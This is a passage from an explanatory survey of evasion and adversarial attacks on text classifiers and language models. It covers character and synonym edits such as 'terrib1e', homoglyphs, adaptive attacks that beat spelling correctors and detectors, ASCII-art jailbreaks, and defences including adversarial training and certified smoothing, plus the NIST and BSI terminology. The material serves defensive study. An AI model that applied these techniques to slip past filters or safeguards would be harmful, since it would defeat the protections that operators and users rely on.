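because merges 3 to 6 must succeed and at least one of merges 1, 2 and 7 must fail. The five occurrences of "terrible" therefore yield 0.89 on average, while the three of "terrific" now yield 1.97. If all the "terrible" reviews are negative and all the "terrific" ones positive, the counting classifier's weight for "terri" moves from ln(1/4) = −1.4 to ln(1.89/2.97) = −0.5. The fragment is still misleading, but much less so.

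Provilkov and colleagues found that translation models trained this way translated better and handled misspelled input better. Training texts are split into more tokens, but the finished model uses the ordinary tokeniser and runs at normal speed. The method helps only with fragmentation. Synonyms and real-word errors usually have familiar tokens anyway, and random cuts don't train a model to ignore invisible characters an attacker inserts between letters.

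Models that read bytes don't use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so they avoid unknown words and glitch tokens. The byte-based model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained coped well with English spelling mistakes, but only about as well as the average model with English noise in general. The *Byte Latent Transformer* of Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, published in December 2024, did better. Its eight-billion-parameter version scored about eight points higher on a noisy test of everyday reasoning than a Llama 3 model trained on the same data. Neither study searched for the most damaging edits, so their results are limited evidence of how well byte-based models resist deliberate attacks.

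Bytes also make inputs longer. The review "A dull film with a terrible ending." has 35 bytes but only eight tokens. Standard attention can compare every position with every other, so the number of comparisons grows from 8² = 64 to 35² = 1,225. The increase is greater for Russian or Greek text because most letters take two bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer avoids much of this extra computation by grouping bytes into longer patches before the main part of the network.

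### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training shows the model attacks together with the right answers. For each training text x with the correct label y, the algorithm searches the permitted edits for the version x′ with the highest loss and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that loss. Over the whole training set, it tries to find

min over θ of the average of [max over x′ of J(θ, x′, y)].

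During adversarial training, the search for edits has to be repeated as the model changes, because edits that fooled it early on may stop working. Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) count adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but add that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

TextFooler averages 1,134 queries per full IMDb film review, so attacking 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million runs of the model, and training requires more than one pass. Developers use faster gradient searches instead, but these may find weaker attacks, and NIST notes that using stronger attacks during training produces more resilient models.

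Accuracy can fall because the model learns to ignore differences that sometimes matter. A classifier that has learned to treat every word spelled similarly to "dull" as "dull" will misjudge some reviews that mention a duel.

The training examples can also be mislabeled. If the algorithm adds TextFooler's altered review of "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" to the training data with the label "positive", it teaches the model that "baffling" and "sappy" are praise. Strict limits on how much an edit can change the meaning reduce this problem but leave fewer attacks to train on. A model trained only on synonym swaps may also remain vulnerable to homoglyphs.

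### Looking for suspicious texts

A defender can refuse a text or send it to a person instead of repairing it. Attacks tend to insert rare words, so Mozes and colleagues' detector replaces the rare words in a review with more common synonyms and flags the review if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a set threshold. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, reached 91.4%. The method has nothing to replace when an attack substitutes only common words, such as "frightening" for "terrible".

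Other detectors use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln P over all tokens).

One defense is a detector that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as improbable. Misspellings and odd synonyms usually raise perplexity, but so do poetry, slang and languages the model handles poorly. The detector also has to run a second language model on every input.

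*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a statistic that takes much less computation, the average number of characters per token. Encoded text, such as a cipher, breaks into many short tokens, and the paper reports near-perfect accuracy in filtering it. Small edits are harder to find this way. The short review has 35 characters in eight tokens, or 4.4 characters per token. If "terrib1e" becomes four tokens and "du1l" three, the average drops to 35/13, or 2.7, which is easy to notice. In a review of 1,200 characters and 270 tokens, the same two edits add five tokens and lower the average only from 4.44 to 4.36. A filter could examine a few words at a time, but then ordinary names and foreign words would trigger it.

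False alarms matter because attacks are probably rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reviews contain an attack, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about one flagged review in 23 is an attack. Writers who use unusual words or several languages would get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

### A guarantee from random deletion

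All the defences so far can fail on an edit that nobody has tried. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the label of a particular text. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. The defender classifies many random variants of the input and outputs the most frequent label. NIST describes the usual version, which adds small random numbers to an image. Characters can't be shifted by small amounts, so *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes random parts of the input instead.

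Suppose the defender deletes each character of a text independently with probability p, and the classifier labels a share μ of the resulting fragments "negative". An attacker then replaces r characters in the text. The random deletion removes all r replaced characters with probability p^r. When it does, the remaining fragment is the same as if the defender had deleted the same positions from the original text.

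In all other cases, assume the worst, which is that every fragment that was "negative" turns "positive". This can affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the fragments. The new share of "negative" is therefore at least

μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − p^r).

With two labels, "negative" keeps its majority if μ′ is above one half, which is certain if

p^r > 3/2 − μ.

In this calculation, the attacker's insertions and deletions do no more harm than replacements, so r can be the Levenshtein distance, which counts all three. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 and 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53, the certificate covers up to five edits.

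| Characters deleted | Certified edits if μ = 0.95 | Certified edits if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 11 | 13 |
| 99% | 59 | 68 |

The drawback is the deletion rate in the first column. With 90% deletion, about three or four characters of the short review remain, and no classifier can judge a film from "d mte". Even a 1,200-character review shrinks to about 120 scattered letters. If the defender deletes only half the characters, this bound can't guarantee the label against even a single edit, however good the classifier is. Huang and colleagues tested the method mainly on malware detection, where they certified the correct label for 91% of the files against up to 128 byte edits. Program files are often large enough to remain recognisable after losing most of their bytes, but film reviews rarely have that much redundancy.

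The defender also has to estimate μ from samples. If 970 of 1,000 random fragments are "negative", a standard inequality by Hoeffding guarantees with 99.9% confidence that μ is at least

0.97 − √(ln 1000 / 2000) = 0.911.

This still gives five certified edits at 90% deletion, but the classifier has to run 1,000 times to classify one review. The proof also assumes the deletions are independent of the attacker's choices, so the attacker must not be able to predict them.

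Certifying a classifier against more edits isn't always better, because a certificate guarantees that the label stays the same even when the edits change the correct label. Deleting "not" and a space, which takes four character edits, turns "This film is not good" into "This film is good". A classifier certified to label the first sentence "negative" under up to five edits must also label the second one "negative".

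Another approach avoids random sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change with Levenshtein distance. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) did this for convolutional classifiers, an older and simpler kind of network. They could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8% of news texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. The method needs only one run of the model per text, but guarantees of this kind are unlikely for a large chatbot soon. According to NIST, exact verification methods are also limited by how much computing they need and which operations they support. Alt and colleagues therefore recommend certified models only "in special cases".

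### Attackers who know the defence

A certificate holds against every attacker who stays within its assumptions. The evidence for any other defence comes from tests, and tests that use old attacks can be badly misleading.

Suppose a developer adds a spelling corrector to the film-review service and resubmits the review with "terrib1e" and "du1l". The corrector repairs both words, so the attack success rate falls to zero. But the attacker can repeat the search with the corrector in place. The scores now include the corrector's effect, so the search drops the typos the corrector repairs and keeps the ones it gets wrong, or turns to synonyms. Only the success rate of this second search shows how well the defence works. An attack designed for the defence it faces is called adaptive.

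Developers have often missed this, according to NIST's account of earlier failures. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences with adaptive attacks and described how to design such attacks. NIST also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Much of this research concerned images, but the reasoning also applies to text.

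Some of the broken defences had only made the gradient useless. A spelling corrector would do this by accident, because it outputs one word or another with nothing in between. A white-box attack that relies on the gradient then stalls, and the model appears robust. A tester can get around this by using the real corrector to compute the answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. According to NIST, this technique defeated several defences based on hiding gradients.

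Limiting the number of queries makes the second search harder but rarely impossible. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and the attack on the seven-word review took 14. If the defence uses a public dictionary or Unicode table, an attacker can also copy the defence and search offline.

Weak defences can still be worth having, because many real attackers don't search so carefully. NIST describes 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images instead of optimisation. By analogy, removing zero-width characters probably stops many real attempts, but it may fail against a determined attacker, so developers shouldn't report the result as robustness.

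### BSI's guide of November 2025

BSI followed its general guide with one on countermeasures, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. The second guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and authorities that operate a pre-trained language model, according to Paganini's *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (2025). BSI collected the measures from public sources, checked that existing tools or software libraries already contain them, and added a checklist, according to the summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026).

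In *BSI*, a summary on the website of the IT company ayedo, Hussain sorts the measures into four levels. Two on the first level deal directly with altered text, namely adversarial training and filtering of the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the rest concern hidden instructions or limit the damage after a successful attack. They include marking off user data from the developer's instructions, isolating processes, and giving the model as few permissions as possible.

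Hussain reports that BSI suggests starting with minimal permissions for the model's actions, labels that make data and decisions traceable, and structured prompts. None of these would help a classifier recognise "terrib1e". A structured prompt can mark where the review begins and ends, but it doesn't change the altered word inside. Minimal permissions still help if the classifier's label triggers an action, such as deleting a review or blocking an account. A wrong label does less harm if a person has to approve the deletion.

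For small text edits, the 2024 guide by Alt and colleagues is more specific than the newer guide. It names spelling checks, look-alike and hidden characters, and synonym lists. The newer guide also covers the surrounding system. The Decoder quotes BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution". Paganini writes that the measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity, and lists adversarial testing among BSI's recommendations.

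### Automated tests with perturber

To test a defence regularly, a developer needs a supply of edits that stay the same from one test to the next. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents an open-source tool from IBM Research for this purpose. Its catalogue has 68 edits in 11 families, including typos, homoglyphs, zero-width spaces, synonyms, changes of layout and paraphrases. Each call applies one edit:

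perturb(text, name, params, seed).

The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so the same call always gives the same result, except for edits that use a language model, such as paraphrases. Tran ran each of the 63 repeatable edits 20 times with five seeds and got identical output every time. A typical call took about 24 millionths of a second, so producing 50,000 altered reviews would take little more than a second, far less than running the classifier on them.

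The tool doesn't contain a model or calculate a score, so a developer would send the original and altered reviews through the complete service, including its cleaning steps, and compare the labels. The catalogue's fixed definitions should also make studies easier to compare, because "typos" can now mean something different in each one.

Tran's preview of a robustness study shows why the developer should compare individual answers as well as overall accuracy. One edit swaps words that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there". On a set of multiple-choice questions, it changed about fifty answers per model but left every model's accuracy almost the same, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

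The evidence that the edits preserve meaning is weaker. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts, all based on only six inputs. It judged the meaning unchanged in every pair with layout changes and in 74% of those with word-level edits. The rate was low for character edits, which Tran attributes to how strongly they alter the text's surface. But the judge is itself a language model, so homoglyphs and broken words may have confused it.

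It also accepted at least one doubtful pair, which changed "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". A developer testing a classifier with such edits should read a sample first, since a changed label may be correct.

The test also makes its edits at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Trying many random seeds and keeping the most damaging result brings the test a little closer to an attack, but it still doesn't use the model's scores to decide which word to alter next. To do that, the developer needs to run a search program such as TextFooler against the complete service with its defences switched on.

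## Where the terms "evasion attack" and "adversarial attack" come from

Researchers who test language models with altered text mostly call the text an adversarial example and the method an adversarial attack. BSI and NIST now classify many of the same edits as evasion attacks. The two names come from two groups of researchers. One began by trying to stop criminals from getting past spam filters and malware detectors, and the other by trying to understand how neural networks recognize images.

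### Spam that gets past a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam detection, fraud detection and similar tasks as a contest with an adversary who manipulates the data, "seeking to make the classifier produce false negatives", which means letting through things it should have caught. The paper warns that a classifier can get worse quickly after deployment as the adversary learns to defeat it.

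A spammer wants spam to be labelled as legitimate and gains nothing from the opposite error. The altered film review fits this description only in some settings. A reviewer who writes "terrib1e" to stay visible is avoiding detection if the website uses the classifier to hide negative reviews, but not if the website only counts favourable reviews, because then there is no filter to avoid.

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also wrote about "an adversary who wishes to avoid detection". Earlier work had assumed that this adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which they considered unrealistic. They studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier "to construct adversarial attacks", and tested their algorithms on spam data. The phrase "adversarial attack" therefore dates back to at least 2005, and it came from research on spam filters rather than image recognition.

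*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers misspelled "bad" words, which are typical of spam, and added "good" words, which are typical of legitimate email. Researchers showed that changing the words with the largest weights first kept the number of edits low and the message readable. The attacker in the counting-classifier example started with "terrible" for the same reason.

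In 2005, spammers began to put their message in an attached image, where a text filter couldn't read it. Developers added text recognition to the filters, and spammers then covered the images with random noise to defeat it. Spammers also used misspellings to get past filters well before researchers tried them on large language models.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues looked beyond spam and classified attacks on machine learning by what the attacker can influence. Biggio and Roli explain that, in this classification, an attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both the training data and later inputs, and exploratory if they can manipulate only the later inputs. They add that these two types are "more commonly known as *poisoning* and *evasion* attacks".

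"Exploratory" covers more than "evasion", though, because an attacker can also send inputs just to gather information. NIST's first draft terminology makes this clear. In the draft, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, use "exploratory" for all attacks on a finished model. They divide these into evasion attacks, which cause a wrong classification, and oracle attacks, which use the model's answers to learn about the model or its training data. Attacks on the film-review classifier would fall into these groups:

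| What the attacker does | Older term | Term in the 2019 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Slips mislabelled reviews into the training data | Causative | Poisoning |
| Writes "terrib1e" in a review for the finished classifier | Exploratory | Evasion |
| Sends many reviews and works out the parameters from the answers | Exploratory | Oracle (extraction) |
| Tests whether a certain review was in the training data | Exploratory | Oracle (membership inference) |

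The older terms describe what the attacker can change, while "evasion" describes the attacker's goal. The attacks in the last two rows are exploratory but not evasion, since the attacker doesn't need any wrong answers.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

"Evasion" appears in the title of a paper from 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. In it, Biggio, Corona and colleagues study attacks in which "the adversary aims to avoid detection by manipulating malicious test samples". The classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for items it considers malicious and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious item x, the attacker looks for an altered version x′ that

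minimises g(x′) subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ D,

where D is the largest change the attacker can make. For a spam email, D might be the number of words the spammer can alter without losing the message. The attack follows the gradient of g, and if the attacker doesn't know the classifier, it uses the gradient of a substitute trained on similar data. One version of the attack also rewards resemblance to known legitimate items, so that the malicious item doesn't merely look unusual.

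The main test involved PDF files that carry malware. Šrndić and Laskov, who are among the paper's eight authors, had previously built a detector for such files and tried to fool it. Biggio and Roli quote the pair's finding that the most aggressive strategy they could think of worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weights. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack mostly failed because it suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. The gradient method worked on nonlinear classifiers too, so the earlier result was not evidence that the detector was strong.

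Even this paper covered more than avoiding detection. Before turning to PDF files, Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the method on images of handwritten digits. A 3 misclassified as a 7 isn't malicious, and no detector is involved.

### Adversarial examples without an attacker

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They wanted to know how stable image classifiers are. A tiny change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so they expected a good network to give the same answer before and after. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and searched for the change r that

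minimises |r| subject to f(x + r) = l,

where f is the network's label for an image. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

Random changes caused far fewer errors. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when their search had altered the digits, although the average change to each pixel was about a sixteenth as large.

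Szegedy and colleagues compare their search to hard-negative mining, a routine way of collecting training examples that a model gets wrong, and they used the altered images to train a better network. Nobody in the experiment wanted the network to fail, so "adversarial" seems to describe how difficult the examples are rather than who made them.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined them as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Their explanation starts with a classifier that multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If every number changes by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

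ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With an invented average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, which is roughly the smallest step that a typical image file can store, the score rises by 10.5. Many invisible changes add up to a large one.

Research on photographs added to the definition the requirement that the change be small and hard to notice. A seven-word film review has too few words for many tiny changes to add up, so an attacker has to make a few larger ones.

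Goodfellow and colleagues mention an adversary only as an imaginary opponent in the mathematics of training. They describe adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error "when the data is perturbed by an adversary". They don't call their method an attack or use the word "evasion".

### The smallest change or the most convincing one

Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, while Biggio and colleagues look for the most convincing wrong answer within a fixed limit. These goals can lead to different edits of the same review. With the weights of the counting classifier, where "frightening" counts as praise, the results are:

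| Edits to the review | Words changed | d | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| "terrible" → "frightening" | 1 | −0.3 | 43% |
| "terrible" → "frightening", "dull" → "du1l" | 2 | −1.1 | 25% |

A search for the smallest change stops after one word, while a search for the lowest score with up to two edits makes both. Suppose the website that hides negative reviews now hides every review with at least a 40% probability of being negative. It would catch the review with one edit but not the one with two. Biggio and colleagues chose their formula because a small shift in the threshold easily stops an attack that only just succeeds.

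Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. The smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker will make as large a change as helps, within the permitted limit. Their criticism is fair for security tests, but it doesn't apply to Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying sensitivity.

Despite these differences, Biggio and Roli treat the two terms as equivalent. Their overview of attacks lists "Evasion (a.k.a. adversarial examples)", and they describe the spam edits of 2004 and 2005 as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. They also use "evasion" for harmless objects, as when a robot's vision system mistakes an altered picture of a laundry detergent for a cup. By 2017, at least some security researchers used "evasion" for any deliberately caused misclassification, whether or not anything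 escaped a filter.

Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly to correct the idea that the field began with the work on deep networks in 2014. They have a personal interest in this because they co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, but the titles and dates support them. Dalvi and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification* about nine years before the term "adversarial example" appeared.

### One phrase, two meanings

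"Adversarial attack" can mean any attack by an adversary on a machine-learning system, or only the making of adversarial examples. The narrower meaning probably arose because "adversarial example" was already the established name for an altered input, so people came to call the method of making one an adversarial attack. Szegedy's group and Goodfellow's group, for example, had not set out to attack anything, but by 2019 Tabassi and colleagues listed both groups' methods among the algorithms for evasion attacks.

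The wider meaning also remained in use. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on malware detectors, uses "adversarial attacks" as the general term. Evasion attacks are one kind, "in which PDF malware is manipulated at test time to evade detection".

Two of the main sources for the NIST draft by Tabassi and colleagues are 2018 surveys with "adversarial attacks" in their titles. The survey by Akhtar and Mian is about computer vision, and the draft cites it for many terms about altered images, such as the "one pixel attack", but not for poisoning. The draft cites the other survey, by Chakraborty and colleagues, for poisoning, false training labels and the extraction of a model's parameters as well. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase in a title which attacks a paper covers.

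The name of the field, "adversarial machine learning", kept its broader meaning. Tabassi and colleagues define it as the design of algorithms that resist security challenges and the study of what attackers can do and the consequences of their attacks. Their classification includes poisoning and the theft of private information, neither of which requires an adversarial example.

Researchers in natural-language processing mostly adopted the vocabulary of image recognition. Jia and Liang called their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added easily noticed sentences to the text to test how well programs understand what they read. Later titles include *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by Morris and colleagues and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* by Roth and colleagues. Vitorino and colleagues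 combined the two terms in the title *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*.

The term "adversarial attack" suits language research because many language tasks, such as translation or judging whether a film review is positive, involve no detector to evade. But a reader who searches only for "evasion attack" will miss much of the research on misspellings and synonyms.

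### NIST's draft of 2019

NIST published the draft by Tabassi and colleagues, NISTIR 8269, in October 2019. They reviewed more than a dozen surveys to find the terms in common use, and *Wild Patterns* was one of their five main sources. They cite it for their definition of an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters inputs "to evade (cause a misclassification) a trained classifier at test time".

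The words in brackets remove the original condition that something malicious must escape detection. Any misclassification is enough, so the altered film review qualifies even if the website only counts opinions. But the definition still requires a classifier, so an edit that makes a chatbot write a worse answer doesn't clearly fit.

The definition also sets no limit on the size of the change. But in the text before the glossary, Tabassi and colleagues describe the attacker as looking for "a small input perturbation". A film review with a long inserted sentence could therefore be an evasion attack by the glossary but not by the description in the text. This description adds a condition from image research to the security term. Their glossary entry for "adversarial example" also repeats the definition by Goodfellow and colleagues almost word for word.

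The draft assigns evasion and oracle attacks to the phase when the model is in use, and poisoning and data access attacks to the training phase. In a data access attack, the attacker obtains training data to build a substitute model. An attacker can also build a substitute model through an oracle attack and use it to prepare an evasion attack.

The glossary has 104 entries but none for "adversarial attack". In the introduction, Tabassi and colleagues contrast "intentional adversarial attacks" with accidental problems such as design flaws and biased data, so they use the phrase in the wide sense. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first version of its current report.

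### Did evasion begin in 1988?

In the 2025 edition of that report, Vassilev and colleagues give a much earlier origin than Biggio and Roli do, tracing evasion attacks to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li before mentioning the spam research of 2004.

The 1988 date is probably a mistake. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* appears to be about learning from training data that an adversary has partly corrupted, which would make it an early study of poisoning. In the evasion setting of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker cannot alter the training data.

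If the 1988 work counts as poisoning, its date seems to conflict with the account of Vassilev and colleagues, who say that researchers discovered the first poisoning attacks in 2006, against a program that generates signatures for computer worms. Both dates can be correct if 1988 refers to a theoretical analysis and 2006 to attacks on practical security systems.

Biggio and Roli briefly mention a better candidate for an evasion attack before 2004. Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials and used them to mislead fingerprint recognition systems. They changed only the input to these systems, though their aim was to pass as somebody else rather than to get past a filter.

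## How NIST and BSI use the terms now

NIST has published three versions of the report that replaced its 2019 draft taxonomy: a public draft in 2023, an edition in January 2024 and another in March 2025. BSI adopted the term "evasion attack" a few months after the January 2024 edition and gave NIST's usage as a reason. The two authorities still differ on what the term covers, mainly with regard to prompt injection.

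### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST (2023) took public comments on its draft from 8 March to 30 September. The draft sorted attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals and capabilities. Later editions use much the same criteria.

NIST's keywords for the January 2024 edition include generative models, chatbots, evasion and poisoning. According to the law firm Baker Botts, that edition covers four major types of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. The news site SecurityWeek lists the same four types but swaps the meanings of predictive and generative AI, describing predictive AI as the kind that creates new content. This error would mislead a reader of the March 2025 edition, where the place of evasion depends on the distinction between predictive and generative AI.

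| Edition | Main types of attack |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Evasion, poisoning, privacy, abuse |
| March 2025, predictive AI | Evasion, poisoning, privacy |
| March 2025, generative AI | Poisoning, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues added an index that numbers the attacks and sorts them by the harm they do. Evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) are both integrity violations, which make a system produce wrong results that suit the attacker. Both appear only under predictive AI. The integrity violations under generative AI include prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and several kinds of poisoning. Prompt injection is also the only entry under misuse, a category specific to generative AI that covers attacks that get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system.

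The rest of the report mostly matches the index. In their introduction, Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only for predictive AI, and they leave it out of their diagram of attacks on generative AI. They write that many attacks on predictive AI also apply to generative AI, but their examples are data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction. The OECD describes the same division in its summary of the report.

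NIST's website contradicts this by listing "evasion, poisoning, privacy, and misuse attacks" for generative AI. These are the four types from the January 2024 edition, with "misuse" in place of "abuse", so the list may be left over from that edition. The 2025 report still has "abuse" among its keywords, although its index now uses "misuse". The report is the better authority on terminology because it explains its categories.

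NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has a note, dated 3 June 2025, about an error on page x, the first page of the index. The note doesn't describe the error but refers readers to a list of possible updates for a future revision. Both evasion entries are on page x, so the error could in principle affect them, but the chapters, like the index, place evasion under predictive AI.

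The index on that page gives the number NISTAML.018 to "prompt injection", but the chapter with that number covers all direct prompting attacks and treats prompt injections as a subset. This may or may not be the error NIST means. The web page mentions no edition after March 2025, although NIST intends to update the report as new attacks emerge.

### What NIST means by evasion

The glossary of the 2025 edition has an entry for "adversarial example" but none for "evasion attack" or "adversarial attack". Vassilev and colleagues instead explain evasion in the chapter on predictive AI, where they write that the attacker's goal is to generate adversarial examples, "samples whose classification can be changed to an arbitrary ...".

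Read literally, this would exclude an attacker who is content with any wrong label. A few pages later, however, they include such untargeted attacks.

They are also inconsistent about how small the change must be. One passage describes an adversarial example as similar to the original input, another says the change is "often" minimal, and the glossary sets no limit. Their real-world examples apply the term even more loosely. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. A picture of another person is not a slightly modified version of an original input. If these attempts count as evasion, a film review with a long inserted sentence should count too.

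The definition of "adversarial example" is also wider than the category of evasion because it covers inputs that cause "misbehavior" as well as misclassification, so it can apply to a chatbot. If someone deliberately misspells a word in an arithmetic problem and a chatbot gives the wrong total, the altered problem is an adversarial example under NIST's glossary, but the index has no evasion entry for generative AI.

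The closest category is probably the direct prompting attack, which the glossary defines as an attack on a generative system by its primary user. But Vassilev and colleagues list the goals of such attacks as enabling misuse, obtaining private information, and manipulating the tools a model can operate. Making a model answer an arithmetic problem wrongly fits none of these well, so much of the research on misspelled arithmetic problems has no obvious place in NIST's index.

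The NIST report uses "adversarial attack" in both the broad and the narrow sense, so it can be cited to support either. Its glossary uses the broad sense when it defines poisoning attacks as "adversarial attacks" on a model during training, and the report also describes adversarial attacks as possible either in training or after deployment. The chapter on evasion uses the narrow sense when it refers to "adversarial attacks for generating adversarial examples".

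### A chatbot in the chapter on evasion

One example in the evasion chapter doesn't fit NIST's own scheme. To illustrate adversarial examples in text, Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack on chatbots in which the attacker draws a word with keyboard characters instead of typing it. They argue that the two versions of the prompt mean exactly the same thing, so the chatbot should treat them alike.

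The example is a good illustration of their point about meaning because the drawing, like a homoglyph, changes the tokens completely while a person can still read the word. But a chatbot is a generative system, and the attack is meant to get around restrictions on its output. In the report's glossary, NIST calls such an attack a jailbreak and classes it as a direct prompting attack. By NIST's definitions, the example belongs in the chapter on generative AI.

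One possible defence of its placement is too broad, because it would make every jailbreak an evasion attack and NIST would no longer need a separate category for jailbreaks. The defence is that a chatbot that either answers or refuses chooses between two options, much as a classifier does, so an edit that changes the choice resembles one that flips a label.

More likely, the example is there because it shows an altered text clearly, and the report doesn't apply its division between systems strictly. The report acknowledges elsewhere that the methods overlap. Its chapter on generative AI compares some direct prompting attacks to the searches used against predictive AI and cites HotFlip, the gradient method for choosing character edits, as a model for these attacks. The chapter also lists changed characters and swapped synonyms among the techniques. The same edit can therefore fall under either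 heading, depending on what the system does and what the attacker wants from it.

### BSI's change of term

BSI used "adversarial attacks" in version 1.0 of its guide to generative AI and changed the term to "evasion attacks" in version 1.1. Alt and colleagues give three reasons in a footnote there: NIST uses "evasion attack" for this category, people often use the two terms interchangeably, and "adversarial attack" tends to mean the whole class of attacks specific to AI.

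BSI had already used the term "evasion attacks" in August 2022, when it listed them next to poisoning, backdoor and privacy attacks and called the whole field "adversarial machine learning". It departed from that usage in the 2023 guide and returned to it in the 2024 revision.

| Date | BSI publication | Term for attacks through the input |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | *Security of AI-Systems* | Evasion attacks |
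| May 2023 | *Generative AI Models*, version 1.0 | Adversarial attacks |
| April 2024 | *Generative AI Models*, version 1.1 | Evasion attacks |
| January 2025 | *Generative AI Models*, version 2.0 | Evasion attacks |
| November 2025 | *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* | Evasion attacks |

BSI also uses the older wording in an undated statement to the German parliament. It groups "Adversarial Attacks" with indirect prompt injections as hidden inputs with manipulative intent, and lists poisoning and privacy attacks separately. This is the narrow sense of the term, since the broad sense would include poisoning. According to Cyber Daily, another BSI report divides attacks in nearly the same way but calls attacks through the input "evasion attacks".

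BSI was right to worry about ambiguity. If a guide has separate chapters called "Adversarial attacks" and "Poisoning attacks", a reader who knows the broad sense of "adversarial attack" will wonder why poisoning isn't in the first chapter. NIST's glossary uses the broad sense, which includes poisoning.

The appeal to NIST is weaker, because BSI uses NIST's word for a category that differs from the one in NIST's current index. In version 1.1, Alt and colleagues divide evasion attacks into small changes to the text, prompt injections and indirect prompt injections. NIST's 2025 index lists the last two separately. BSI couldn't have known this in April 2024, when it cited NIST's January edition. But its November 2025 guide, published eight months after NIST's new index, still treats hidden instructions as evasion attacks.

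### BSI's later versions

Version 2.0 keeps the chapter title "Evasion Attacks" but no longer has the footnote there. Alt and colleagues now use the heading "direct prompt manipulation" for users who try to make a model break its rules. They call this a jailbreak if the developer trained the rules into the model, and a prompt injection if the rules are in the instructions that precede the user's text. NIST instead defines a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get around restrictions. It defines a prompt injection by its method, which is to exploit the way a system joins untrusted text to trusted instructions, so a single attack can be both.

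Alt and colleagues narrowed the entry on small text changes by adding that the attacker wants other people either not to notice the changes or to consider them irrelevant, and that the text must stay understandable and keep the same content. Writing "Terrib1e" in a film review meets these conditions. A misleading inserted sentence may not, but it would still be an evasion attack under the chapter's general definition, which includes inserted sentences.

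They also changed the numbers of the risks, which can confuse anyone who compares the versions:

| Number | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R23 | Small changes to the text | Reconstructing content from embeddings |
| R24 | Prompt injections | Model theft |
| R26 | Poisoned training data | Direct prompt manipulation |
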